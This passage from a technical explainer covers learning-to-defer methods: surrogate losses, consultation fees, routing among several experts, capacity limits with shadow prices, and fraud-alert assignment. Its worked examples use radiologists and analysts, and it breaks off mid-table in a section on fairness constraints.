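Mozannar and different co-authors proposed a remedy in 2023. When the expert is right, their loss takes a single logarithm of the sum of the two outputs. The confident system's outputs add up to 1, so its loss is zero. They proved that this surrogate is realizable H-consistent but could not determine whether it is Bayes-consistent. Mao and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is.

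| Surrogate, without a fee | Bayes-consistent | Realizable H-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and co-authors | No | Yes |
| Softmax | Yes | No |
| One-versus-all | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and co-authors, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The proof for the 2023 surrogate covers only the case in which the cost of deferring is the expert's error. To include fees, Mao and colleagues developed a wider family of surrogates. The simplest member replaces each logarithm with a straight line and comes to

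1 − (output for the correct class) − (1 − cost of deferring) × (output for "defer").

This surrogate equals the average deferral loss of a system that picks its action at random, using its outputs as the probabilities. For example, if the outputs are 0.6 for the correct class, 0.1 for a wrong class and 0.3 for "defer", the expert is right and the fee is 0.10, the average loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.13. The surrogate never gives credit for a wrong class, so it avoids the smoothing that harmed the softmax loss. It has both kinds of consistency as long as the total cost of deferring, which is the expert's error plus the fee, is at most 1.

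The surrogate also has drawbacks. It is almost flat where the network is confident of a wrong answer, which can slow training. Realizable H-consistency also loses most of its value when there is a consultation fee. Every consultation then adds to the deferral loss, so the loss can be zero only if the system never consults anyone and never errs, in which case it doesn't need an expert.

For some surrogates, a bound shows how close the deferral loss must be to its minimum when the surrogate is close to its own. For the 2023 surrogate, if there is no fee and the system can represent any rule, coming within 0.02 of the surrogate's minimum guarantees coming within 0.20 of the minimum deferral loss. For the straight-line version, the bound is the same 0.02 multiplied by K + 1, where K is the number of classes. This gives 0.06 for two classes but 2.02 for a hundred, which guarantees nothing because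 an error adds only 1 to the loss.

### A benchmark without a fee

Mao and colleagues tested six surrogates on offensive posts, on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, and on CIFAR-10H, a version of the ten-class photographs that includes people's labels. The six include the surrogates already described, an earlier extension of the softmax loss to general costs, and a compromise between the logarithmic and linear losses. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, counting decisions by both the model and the expert, averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of CIFAR-10H images that the model kept.

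| Surrogate | Offensive posts | COMPAS | CIFAR-10H | Kept, CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.60% | 66.33% | 96.27% | 64.33% |
| One-versus-all | 92.18% | 66.33% | 96.25% | 67.88% |
| Extended softmax | 92.05% | 66.67% | 96.75% | 65.68% |
| Mozannar and co-authors, 2023 | 91.83% | 66.00% | 96.63% | 66.63% |
| Compromise | 92.20% | 66.17% | 96.80% | 76.77% |
| Straight line | 91.97% | 66.83% | 96.57% | 77.37% |

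The best and worst surrogates differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Individual runs often varied by about as much, with a standard deviation as high as 2.27 points on COMPAS, so the stronger guarantees brought no clear gain. Bayes consistency and realizable H-consistency describe what happens under ideal conditions, and these datasets offer neither unlimited data nor a perfect system.

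The surrogates differ much more in how often they defer. On CIFAR-10H, the system trained with the softmax loss sent the expert 35.67% of the images, while the one trained with the straight-line surrogate sent 22.63% and was slightly more accurate. Consultations were free in this experiment. At a fee of 0.10 each, the average deferral loss would be 0.073 for the first system and 0.057 for the second, and fees would account for most of the difference.

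Newer surrogates sometimes defer more than older ones. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) tested a straight-line surrogate for several experts on photographs of house numbers, with two simulated experts and again no fee. Their system classified only 27.11% of the images itself, compared with 78.93% for an older surrogate, and accuracy rose from 95.78% to 96.08%. At a fee of 0.10, the cost of the extra consultations would far exceed the gain in accuracy. Without a fee, the benchmark hardly separates systems that consult experts sparingly from those that do so constantly.

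### Training together or adding deferral later

A designer can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that each adapts to the other, or add the rule to a classifier that is already trained.

Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together, using an example with two groups of cases. The classifier can separate classes only with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone is optimized for both groups and fits neither, but one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

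Suppose, for illustration, that the larger group makes up 60% of cases, the classifier trained alone errs on 30% of each group, the expert is no better than chance on the smaller group, and the fee is 0.10. Both systems send the larger group to the expert, at an average cost of 0.06 per case. The classifier trained alone errs on 30% of the remaining cases, which adds 0.12, for a total of 0.18. If the classifier trained together with the rule can fit the smaller group perfectly, the total is 0.06.

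The advantage of joint training comes from the model's limited flexibility. A network flexible enough to fit both groups would lose nothing if trained separately, and Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that separate training is consistent when the system can represent any rule. Modern networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but the small, cheap models that benefit most from an expert may not be.

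The case for adding deferral after a model is trained is partly practical. A clinic that buys its model from a company may have no way to retrain it, and radiologists change jobs more often than clinics replace software. With a separate deferral rule, the clinic can adjust for a new radiologist or fee without changing the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) studies only this post-hoc setting and confirms that the optimal rule also holds for a fixed classifier.

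Theoretical guarantees also exist for a finished model. Mao and colleagues treat the finished model and the human as two experts and train a rule that chooses between them. Their surrogate weights the two sides by the model's cost and the expert's, as in the post-hoc training of a "defer" score, and they prove that it can have both kinds of consistency. However, the guarantee concerns the best rule for the given model, and no deferral rule can recover capacity that the model used on cases the expert would have handled anyway.

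In the experiments with fees by Narasimhan and colleagues, post-hoc methods, which work on a finished model, usually beat joint training. The first stage of both post-hoc methods was itself joint training with the expert's answers and a fee of zero, so the network could already adapt to the expert before the fee was introduced. The results therefore show that it is better to leave the fee out of the classifier's training, but not that the expert should be left out as well.

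## Choosing among experts with different fees

When a clinic can consult several radiologists with different fees, the system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Mao and colleagues give each expert her own consultation fee, so the loss for deferring to an expert is her error plus her fee.

Let *e*₁ and β₁ be the first expert's chance of error and fee, *e*₂ and β₂ the second expert's, and so on. The expected loss is *m*, the model's chance of error, if the system decides, and the chosen expert's total if it defers. The system can still treat each case separately, so the optimal rule is to take whichever option has the smallest value among

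*m*, *e*₁ + β₁, *e*₂ + β₂, and so on for every expert.

Suppose a general radiologist charges 0.04 and a breast specialist charges 0.12.

| Image | Model's error | Generalist's error | Generalist's error plus fee | Specialist's error | Specialist's error plus fee | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Generalist |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.18 | Specialist |
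| F | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Model |

The specialist is the most accurate reader on all three images, but the system sends her only one. Her fee is 0.08 higher than the generalist's, so she is the better choice only when her chance of error is more than 0.08 lower. Her chance of error is lower by 0.05 on image D and by 0.24 on image E. If an error on image D cost 4 instead of 1, her advantage there would be worth 0.20, so the system should send her that image too.

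The best choices have a total expected loss of 0.40. The total would be 0.43 with only the specialist available and 0.56 with only the generalist. Under the optimal rule, adding another expert never raises the expected loss, because the system can always choose not to consult her.

### Consulting several experts at once

In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) extend learning to defer so that a system can consult several experts on one case, as hospitals often do when they bring a cancer patient's case to a tumour board of radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons. Their system ranks the model and all the experts by expected error plus fee, then consults the *k* with the lowest totals. With a *k* of 2, it would choose the specialist (0.18) and the generalist (0.34) for image E. The ranking does not depend on *k*, so a clinic can train the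 system once and change *k* later.

This choice is optimal for a loss that adds up the errors and fees of everyone consulted. However, that loss cannot determine how many people to ask, because each extra person adds to the sum, which is therefore always lowest when *k* is 1. The sum also does not account for how the answers combine, so it treats two radiologists who always make the same mistakes like two who make different ones.

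Montreuil and colleagues therefore train a second function to choose how many experts to consult on each case. Its loss is the error of the experts' combined answer, such as a majority vote, plus a penalty that grows with their total fees. Suppose three radiologists are equally accurate on an image, make mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, and the penalty equals their total fee.

| Each reader's error | Fee per reader | Expected cost of asking one | Expected cost of asking three |
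|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.178 |

Asking three experts is better only in the first row, where the image is hard and the fee is low. The vote helps there only because their mistakes are independent. If the three always made the same mistakes, asking all of them would cost 0.160 and be no more accurate than asking one.

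The main test used California house prices and six trained models. When the group was scored by its most accurate member, choosing how many models to consult for each case gave a typical error of 6.23, with 4.77 models consulted on average and fees of 0.156. Consulting a fixed number of models gave a similar error, 6.21, only when all six were used, with fees of 0.20. This measure overstates how well large groups perform, because nobody knows in advance which member will be closest. Averaging the group's answers is more realistic, and choosing the number for each case had a larger advantage under that measure. With fees of 0.095, its error was 8.53, compared with 10.08 for a fixed number.

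### Buying information for an expert

Giving an expert more information is sometimes cheaper than asking a better expert. Suppose the clinic can obtain a woman's earlier mammograms for 0.03, and that they would lower the generalist's chance of error on image E from 0.30 to 0.09. The generalist's total would fall from 0.34 to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.16, which is less than the specialist's 0.18. If the earlier mammograms would lower the specialist's chance of error only from 0.06 to 0.05, they would raise the specialist's total to 0.20. The best choice is then the generalist with the earlier mammograms, although the specialist is the better choice without them.

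Montreuil and colleagues derive the general rule in their work on expert-conditional advice. The system has to choose before it sees the extra information, so it relies on expected error. For each expert, it finds the source of information with the lowest sum of expected error and price, counting "no source" as an option. It then adds each expert's fee and picks the expert and source with the lowest total.

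Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural way to train a system to choose both an expert and a source, multiplying a surrogate loss for one choice by a surrogate loss for the other, can favour the wrong expert even with unlimited data. In their example, the first expert costs 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with one, while the second costs 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without a source. One version of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of her two costs multiplied together, and the system picks the expert with the lower score. The first expert's high cost with a source raises her score to 0.60, so the system picks the second expert, who scores 0.40.

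Their own method estimates the error of every pairing of an expert with a source of extra information, and adds the fees only when the system chooses among them. It uses one expert, working without extra information, as a reference because her answer is available for every past case. Suppose the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, and a certain pairing is wrong on 60% of those cases and on 10% of the rest. The pairing's chance of error is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The method can use every past case to estimate the reference expert's error, including cases where nobody bought the extra information.

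The researchers tested the method on checking factual claims, where the sources were retrieved passages of text, and on detecting fraud, where they were further details of a transaction. The method had the lowest average loss at every price they tried, but the margins were small. At one price for each task, its loss was 0.576 on the claims and 0.253 on fraud, compared with 0.584 and 0.258 for a standard surrogate. All the experts were programs. The researchers also measured the loss on the same data that they used to choose some of the method's settings, which tends to make results look better.

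### Cascades that end with a human

All the systems above choose whom to consult before receiving any answers. A cascade instead consults one source at a time, usually starting with the cheapest, and stops when an answer seems reliable enough.

Fanconi and van der Schaar presented a cascade of this kind at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. A small language model answers first, and the system either accepts its answer or runs a larger model. It then either accepts the result or abstains and hands the question to a human. The objective combines errors with separate penalties for computation and abstention, so a designer can make the system run the large model more readily without making it interrupt a person more readily.

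Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of error on a certain kind of question. Running the large model costs 0.02. The large model has high confidence on half of these questions, where its chance of error is 4%, and low confidence on the other half, where its chance of error is 40%. Abstaining costs 0.15, which covers the human's time and occasional mistakes.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
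| Accept the small model's answer | 0.300 |
| Run the large model and accept its answer | 0.240 |
| Go straight to the human | 0.150 |
| Run the large model and ask the human only if it is unsure | 0.115 |

The last policy has the lowest cost because the large model answers half the questions and identifies which of the others need a human. But each consultation in a cascade adds to the total cost. If the large model were unsure about every question of this kind, the same policy would cost 0.170, and skipping the large model would be better.

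If the penalty for abstaining is the same for every question, the final step is Chow's rule, which doesn't account for how good the human is at each question. Replacing the fixed penalty with the human's estimated error plus their fee would correct this, but the system would then need records of the human's past answers.

### Why more experts can make a system worse

An extra expert cannot raise the expected loss under the optimal rule, but she can make a trained system less accurate. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They simulated dog experts, each specializing in a different five breeds. An expert was right 85% of the time on her own breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. The system became less accurate as the researchers added experts, even though each new one knew her five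 breeds better than the others did.

The surrogate loss causes this. With several experts, the softmax method has one "defer" output per expert, and the best outputs are still proportional to the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies. Each new expert increases the sum of the accuracies while the class probabilities still add up to 1, so the classes get a smaller share of the output.

In the earlier example of an image with a 70% chance of cancer and a radiologist who is right 95% of the time, the best outputs for "cancer" and "no cancer" differed by 0.21. With eight such radiologists, the weights add up to 1 + 8 × 0.95 = 8.6, so the best outputs are 0.08 and 0.03, which differ by only 0.05. "Cancer" still has the larger output, but the network needs much more accurate training to learn this. Fees cause underfitting in a similar way, but leaving the fee out until the end doesn't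 help here because there is no fee.

Training also gives too much weight to less useful cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the softmax loss gives a case more influence for every expert who got it right. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, but the system most needs to learn from those where deferring is a close decision.

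Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"). For each training case, it considers only the experts who were right and rewards the one with the highest current score. The weights then add up to 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so their total is never more than 2. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the whole system got wrong.

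| Number of dog experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-versus-all | One-versus-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% | 45.77% | 42.41% |
| 12 | 46.36% | 41.50% | 57.66% | 42.45% |
| 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% | 66.56% | 42.25% |

PiCCE stopped the decline, but its error barely fell as the number of experts grew from 4 to 20. Results with real experts were mixed. On the MiceBone image collection, increasing the number of experts from two to eight raised the softmax system's error from 15.17% to 16.72% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.23% to 13.35%. On another image collection, Chaoyang, the softmax system's error rose from 1.32% to 3.35%, and PiCCE's rose less, from 1.22% to 2.04%.

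PiCCE can also keep a system from learning to choose a good specialist. Suppose the generalist and the specialist are both right on a training case, and the generalist has a slightly higher score. PiCCE raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's. The generalist is then more likely to have the higher score on the next case they both get right, so a small initial difference can keep growing. In an artificial test of this problem by Montreuil and colleagues, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the rare specialist on cases that the specialist and other experts all got right.

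Their alternative separates the classes from the experts by using a softmax for the classes and a one-versus-all estimate of each expert's accuracy. Adding an expert therefore takes no probability away from the classes or the other experts. In the artificial test, this system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were mostly right on the same photographs.

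| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier with no experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

PiCCE and the asymmetric softmax both did worse than a classifier that never consulted anyone. The separate estimates did better than that classifier by only about one percentage point. On a task of predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with five other models as experts, deferring made the system with separate estimates less accurate. The whole system was right 93.4% of the time, while its own classifier would have been right 94.1% of the time without deferring.

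In each of these papers, the authors' own method performed best on tests they chose, and the main comparisons had no fees. Separate estimates have a practical advantage when experts charge different amounts. Each estimate is the probability that an expert is correct, so a clinic can subtract it from one to get her chance of error, add her fee and compare the totals. As with threshold correction, a change in price needs no retraining.

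### The cost of expert answers for training

A system that consults experts sparingly once deployed may still need many of their answers during training, because standard methods require every expert's answer on every training case. At the Swedish analysis's figure of €4.8 per examination, having two radiologists each read 10,000 training images would cost €96,000.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by asking at most one expert about each case. The correct answers are already known, so the method has to find out only where each expert goes wrong. It starts with a large set of candidate deferral rules and handles each training case in four steps:

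1. It picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. It measures how much the remaining rules disagree about this expert on this case, on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is the probability of asking her.
3. If it asks her, it records the answer with a weight equal to one divided by the overall chance of asking.
4. It discards any rule whose weighted loss so far is clearly worse than the best rule's.

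With ten experts and a disagreement of 0.25, the chance of asking a particular expert is 0.1 × 0.25, or one in 40, so her answer gets a weight of 40. The weights make up for the answers the method didn't collect, so on average each rule's estimated loss is the same as if every expert had answered. As the method discards rules, the remaining ones tend to agree more, so it asks fewer questions. If one rule fits perfectly, the number of answers needed grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases need at most about twice as many answers. If no rule fits well, this saving can disappear.

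The researchers tested the method on ten public datasets with one simulated expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed on the others. The system was about as accurate as one trained on every expert's answers. It used roughly 35–40% as many answers on two-class datasets and less than 30% as many on the others. For the two radiologists, using 40% of the answers would reduce the bill from €96,000 to €38,400.

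Much of this saving comes from asking no more than one expert per case. With two experts, that limit alone removes half the questions, so measuring disagreement reduced the share of questions asked only from 50% to 35–40%. With 26 experts, as in a dataset with one class for each letter of the alphabet, the limit removes 96%. The experts' errors also followed the classes exactly, which made them unusually easy to learn. The tests did not include consultation fees.

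The same problem arises when the clinic pays for information as well as for answers. In their work on advice, Montreuil and colleagues compared two ways of spending a fixed budget for training data. With four sources, 8,000 purchases can cover all the sources for 2,000 cases, or one source for each of 8,000 cases. Spreading the purchases over more cases gave a lower average loss at all nine budgets for checking claims, and at eight of nine for detecting fraud. With 8,000 purchases on the fraud data, the loss was 0.256 with one source per case and 0.263 with all four. Much of the advantage comes from the reference expert's answers, which are available for every case without buying a source, so covering more cases gives the system more of them to learn from.

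## Fixed limits on expert capacity

A fee controls an expert's workload only indirectly. A radiologist with time for 40 images today can't read a 41st, whatever the fee. Many organisations therefore limit the number of consultations instead. An expert's capacity is the number of cases she can take in a given period. If every case takes her the same time, the best use of that capacity is to rank the cases by how much she is expected to improve on the model and send her the top ones.

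### Ranking by expected gain

Suppose five images arrive in a batch and the radiologist has time for two. The expected gain from deferring an image is *m* − *e*, the model's chance of error minus hers.

| Image | Model's error | Expert's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

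If the model decides all five images, the expected number of errors is 1.47. Sending images 1 and 2 to the radiologist lowers it to 0.95. No other pair does better, because each image takes one slot and the reductions in expected errors add up. Ranking the images by the model's uncertainty would send images 3 and 1 instead, giving 1.02 expected errors. Image 5 should stay with the model even if the radiologist has time for all five.

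In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of ranking to photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's 4%. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered the overall error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so doctors could not improve accuracy on those.

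Part of this improvement came from second opinions. The limit applied to the total number of readings, so when the algorithm handled some photographs, experts could read others more than once. For example, if the limit averages one reading per photograph and the algorithm handles half of the photographs, experts can read each of the rest twice.

### The shadow price

Each limit on consultations leads to the same decisions as any fee within a certain range. The ranges for the five images are as follows.

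| Slots | Images deferred | Expected errors | Fees with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.47 | Above 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.74 | 0 to 0.06 |

With two slots, any fee between 0.15 and 0.22 can serve as the shadow price. A fee above 0.22 would exclude the last image admitted, which has a gain of 0.22. A fee below 0.15 would make it worth deferring image 3 too, the first one left out, which has a gain of 0.15. In a large batch, the last case admitted and the first one left out have almost the same gain, so the range shrinks to practically a single number.

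Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove the general result. If the expert can take at most a share *b* of all cases, the best rule for any given model is to defer when the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the number *t*, zero or greater, that minimises the average over all cases of

*t* × *b* + max(gain − *t*, 0).

For the five images and two slots, *b* is 0.4. Summed over the images, this expression is 0.57 when *t* is 0.10 and 0.55 when *t* is 0.25. Its minimum is 0.52, for any *t* between 0.15 and 0.22, which equals the total gain from deferring images 1 and 2. If the expert has more slots than there are cases worth deferring, the threshold is zero, because an extra slot would add no gain.

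The lower end of the range is the gain from one more slot, so a clinic can use it to decide whether to buy more of the radiologist's time. Suppose again that a wrong reading costs €48 and an examination €4.80. A third slot would prevent 0.15 expected errors, worth €7.20, so the clinic should buy it. A fourth would prevent 0.06, worth €2.88, which is less than the examination fee. When the clinic pays a fee and also has a limit, the system should defer if the gain exceeds the fee plus the shadow price. The fee in this example is equivalent to 0.10 errors, so with two slots the shadow price is between 0.05 and 0.12.

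### When a fee cannot replace a limit

A fee can't divide cases that have the same gain. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, give an example in which the expert is always right and the model is no better than a coin toss on any case. Every gain is 0.50, so the system defers everything at a lower fee and nothing at a higher one. If the expert can take only 30% of the cases, the best policy is to send her any 30%, which gives an error rate of 35%. A program that searches for the right fee will settle on 0.50. If it defers only when the gain exceeds the fee, it will defer nothing, and the error rate will be 50%. Choosing at random which of the tied cases to defer solves the problem.

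A fee that produces the right workload on average can defer far too many or too few images in a small batch. Suppose each image independently has a 20% chance of a gain above the fee. In a batch of 10,000, the system defers 2,000 images on average, with a standard deviation of 40, or 2% of the workload. In a batch of 100, it defers 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, or 20%. Ranking always fills the slots exactly, but the system must wait for the whole batch before making its first decision, whereas a fee lets it decide each case on arrival.

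Cases that take different amounts of time cause another difficulty. Suppose the radiologist has ten minutes, image 1 takes six, and each of the others takes five. Sending image 1 gains 0.30 and leaves too little time for another image, while sending images 2 and 3 gains a total of 0.37. No price per minute makes the system send only images 2 and 3, because image 1 has the highest gain per minute, and any price low enough to admit the other two also admits image 1.

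This is the knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best deferral rule under a budget can be equally hard if the rule must treat all cases of one kind alike, since common kinds use up more of the budget than rare ones. Letting the rule defer some cases at random removes the difficulty. In the example, the system could always send image 1 and send image 2 with a probability of 80%. The expected gain is 0.476 and the expected time is exactly ten minutes, but most of the time the radiologist would need eleven.

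If several experts have separate limits, each needs her own price. Suppose that the generalist and the specialist have one slot each.

| Image | Gain from the generalist | Gain from the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A system that fills the slots in order of gain sends image G to the specialist and image H to the generalist, for a total gain of 0.32. Swapping the two experts raises the total to 0.50. Charging the same fee for both experts can't produce this better assignment, because both images would go to the specialist. If the fee is 0.10 for the specialist and 0 for the generalist, image G goes to the generalist and image H to the specialist.

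*Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) proves a similar rule for distributing requests among running AI models. At the best prices, each class of requests goes to the model where its value minus the price is highest, and the system splits a class between models only when they tie. The best prices need not be unique, as the ranges for the five images show. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) studies how much capacity to place at different posts. It treats a post's shadow price as the exact value of a little more capacity only where the best plan and the best prices are both locally unique.

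A system can also find the prices by trial and error. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses a running tally, called a virtual queue, of each agent's work beyond its share, and derives the agent's price from that tally. In a simulation, two agents had target shares of 30% and 70% of the tasks. Their actual shares matched these targets to three decimal places, and the difference between their prices averaged 0.471 over the last 500 tasks, close to the theoretical value of 0.481.

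Finally, the right fee depends on the mix of cases. A fee of 0.20 fills both slots for the five images in the example. If the next batch has three images like image 1 and two like image 2, the system sends all five to the radiologist at the same fee. If the batch has only images like 3 and 4, it sends none, and the radiologist's time goes unused. Ranking adapts to each batch, though it can't save a slot for a harder batch the next day.

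### Training for a known limit

A limit on consultations also affects how far the model can specialise in the cases it will keep, and this specialisation is the main advantage of training the model together with the deferral rule. Okati and colleagues' method starts with a model trained to decide every case and improves it in rounds. Each round, the method ranks the training cases by the model's loss minus the human's, assigns the top share *b* to the human, and trains the model on the rest. Under mild conditions, the whole system's loss falls in every round.

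Alves and colleagues argue against this kind of specialisation because, when experts are unavailable, the model has to decide cases it was trained to neglect. Specialisation is therefore safer where expert capacity is stable, as it might be in a clinic with a fixed number of readings per day. A team with changing shifts has more reason to train the model on all cases.

Because the losses on new cases are unknown, Okati and colleagues train a second model to imitate the decisions to defer or keep that their ranking made on past cases. Charusaie and Samadi prove that such labels can discard essential information. Suppose that a system cannot tell a clinic's images apart, and that it labels a past image "defer" only if the radiologist was right and the model wrong. In each of two clinics, the model is right on two-thirds of the images. The first clinic's radiologist is right on every image,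 while the second's is right only on the third that the model gets wrong. The system labels a third of the images "defer" in both clinics, but with unlimited capacity the first clinic should defer every image and the second should defer none. A system that estimates the radiologist's and the model's chances of error separately can tell the clinics apart.

### Assigning fraud alerts to a team

Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework", which estimates errors separately and then assigns a whole batch at once. It has three parts:

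1. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent.
2. A single model of the whole team estimates the chance that each analyst would decide the case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
3. A solver assigns every case in the batch either to the classifier or to one analyst. It looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions that gives each analyst the specified number of cases.

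The third part is a constraint program, a problem stated as a list of conditions that a solution must satisfy. CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, finds good assignments quickly, and running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement. Finding a provably optimal assignment can take exponentially longer as the batch grows. Only this part uses the analysts' limits, so if an analyst takes a day off, the organisation can set her limit to zero without retraining anything.

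DeCCaF accounts for unequal costs by giving costly errors more weight when it trains the two models. This correctly determines who should decide a given case, but it can lead the solver to assign scarce expert time to the wrong cases. Suppose that missing a fraud costs 1 and rejecting an honest customer costs 0.057. The average weight is then about 0.53 for an application with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.08 for one with a 2% chance. A gain of 0.2 in the weighted estimate therefore saves 0.11 on the first application, while a gain of 0.3 saves only 0.02 on the second. A solver that adds up the weighted estimates would choose the second. Multiplying each estimate by the average weight of its case would fix this.

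The researchers tested DeCCaF on a million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones. Of the artificial applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and only these went to either an analyst or the classifier. The researchers created six scenarios by varying how many applications the model flagged and the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud.

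For each scenario, the researchers created a new team of nine synthetic analysts. An analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the alert model's score, with weights that varied by analyst. The training data contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst, from a period in which alerts went to analysts at random. In the test, the classifier and each of the nine analysts received about a tenth of the alerts. They ran 25 variations of each scenario, with different training data and capacity limits.

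The table shows the average cost per hundred alerts, on a scale where a missed fraud costs 1. The first column shows the share of honest applications that the alert model was set to flag. The one-versus-all method uses a separate model to estimate each analyst's accuracy and sends each alert to the analyst with the highest estimate, or to the next best if that analyst has no capacity left.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
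|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They don't say which method they compared it with, but the figure is close to the 8.8% average difference from one-versus-all in the table. DeCCaF was significantly better than that method in five of the six scenarios. In the table's first row, it was not significantly better than random assignment. When false alarms were given this little weight, the estimates of the analysts' accuracy ranked their decisions worse than chance.

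Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's advantage over one-versus-all to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF also assigns the whole batch at once, while one-versus-all fills the analysts' slots alert by alert, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The researchers also limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts so that the test would involve every analyst, although in practice a classifier could decide any number. The results are therefore better evidence about how to choose among analysts than about when to consult one.

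Ranking and assignment can also distort how an organisation judges its staff. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may appear to be getting worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

### Maximising accuracy under several limits

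A budget for deferrals is one of several limits an organisation may need to respect. A court might also require that a system predict reoffending at similar rates for two groups of defendants, a condition called demographic parity. Charusaie and Samadi developed a general method for maximising accuracy under such limits. The method first estimates probabilities and then adjusts the decisions made from them, an approach called post-processing.

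The method builds on a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved for statistical tests. A test for an effect should detect it as often as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms below a limit. The best test computes how much more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and reports an effect when this ratio exceeds a threshold determined by the limit on false alarms.

Charusaie and Samadi generalise the lemma to any number of actions and limits. For each case, the system gives every possible answer, and deferring, a score of

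expected accuracy − *k*₁ × (contribution to the first limit) − *k*₂ × (contribution to the second limit) − …

and takes the action with the highest score. The numbers *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the same for every case. When the only limit is a budget for deferrals, deferring contributes 1 and answering contributes 0. The system then defers when the expert's expected accuracy exceeds the model's by more than *k*₁, so *k*₁ is the shadow price.

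For demographic parity, predicting that a defendant will reoffend has a penalty in one group and a bonus in the other. Each is *k* divided by the group's share of all defendants. If the groups are equally large and *k* is 0.05, both are 0.10. Deferring has the same penalty or bonus multiplied by the chance that the expert will predict reoffending. If this chance is 50% for two defendants who differ only in their group, deferring has a penalty of 0.05 for one and a bonus of 0.05 for the other.

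| Action | Expected accuracy | Score in the first group | Score in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict reoffending | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
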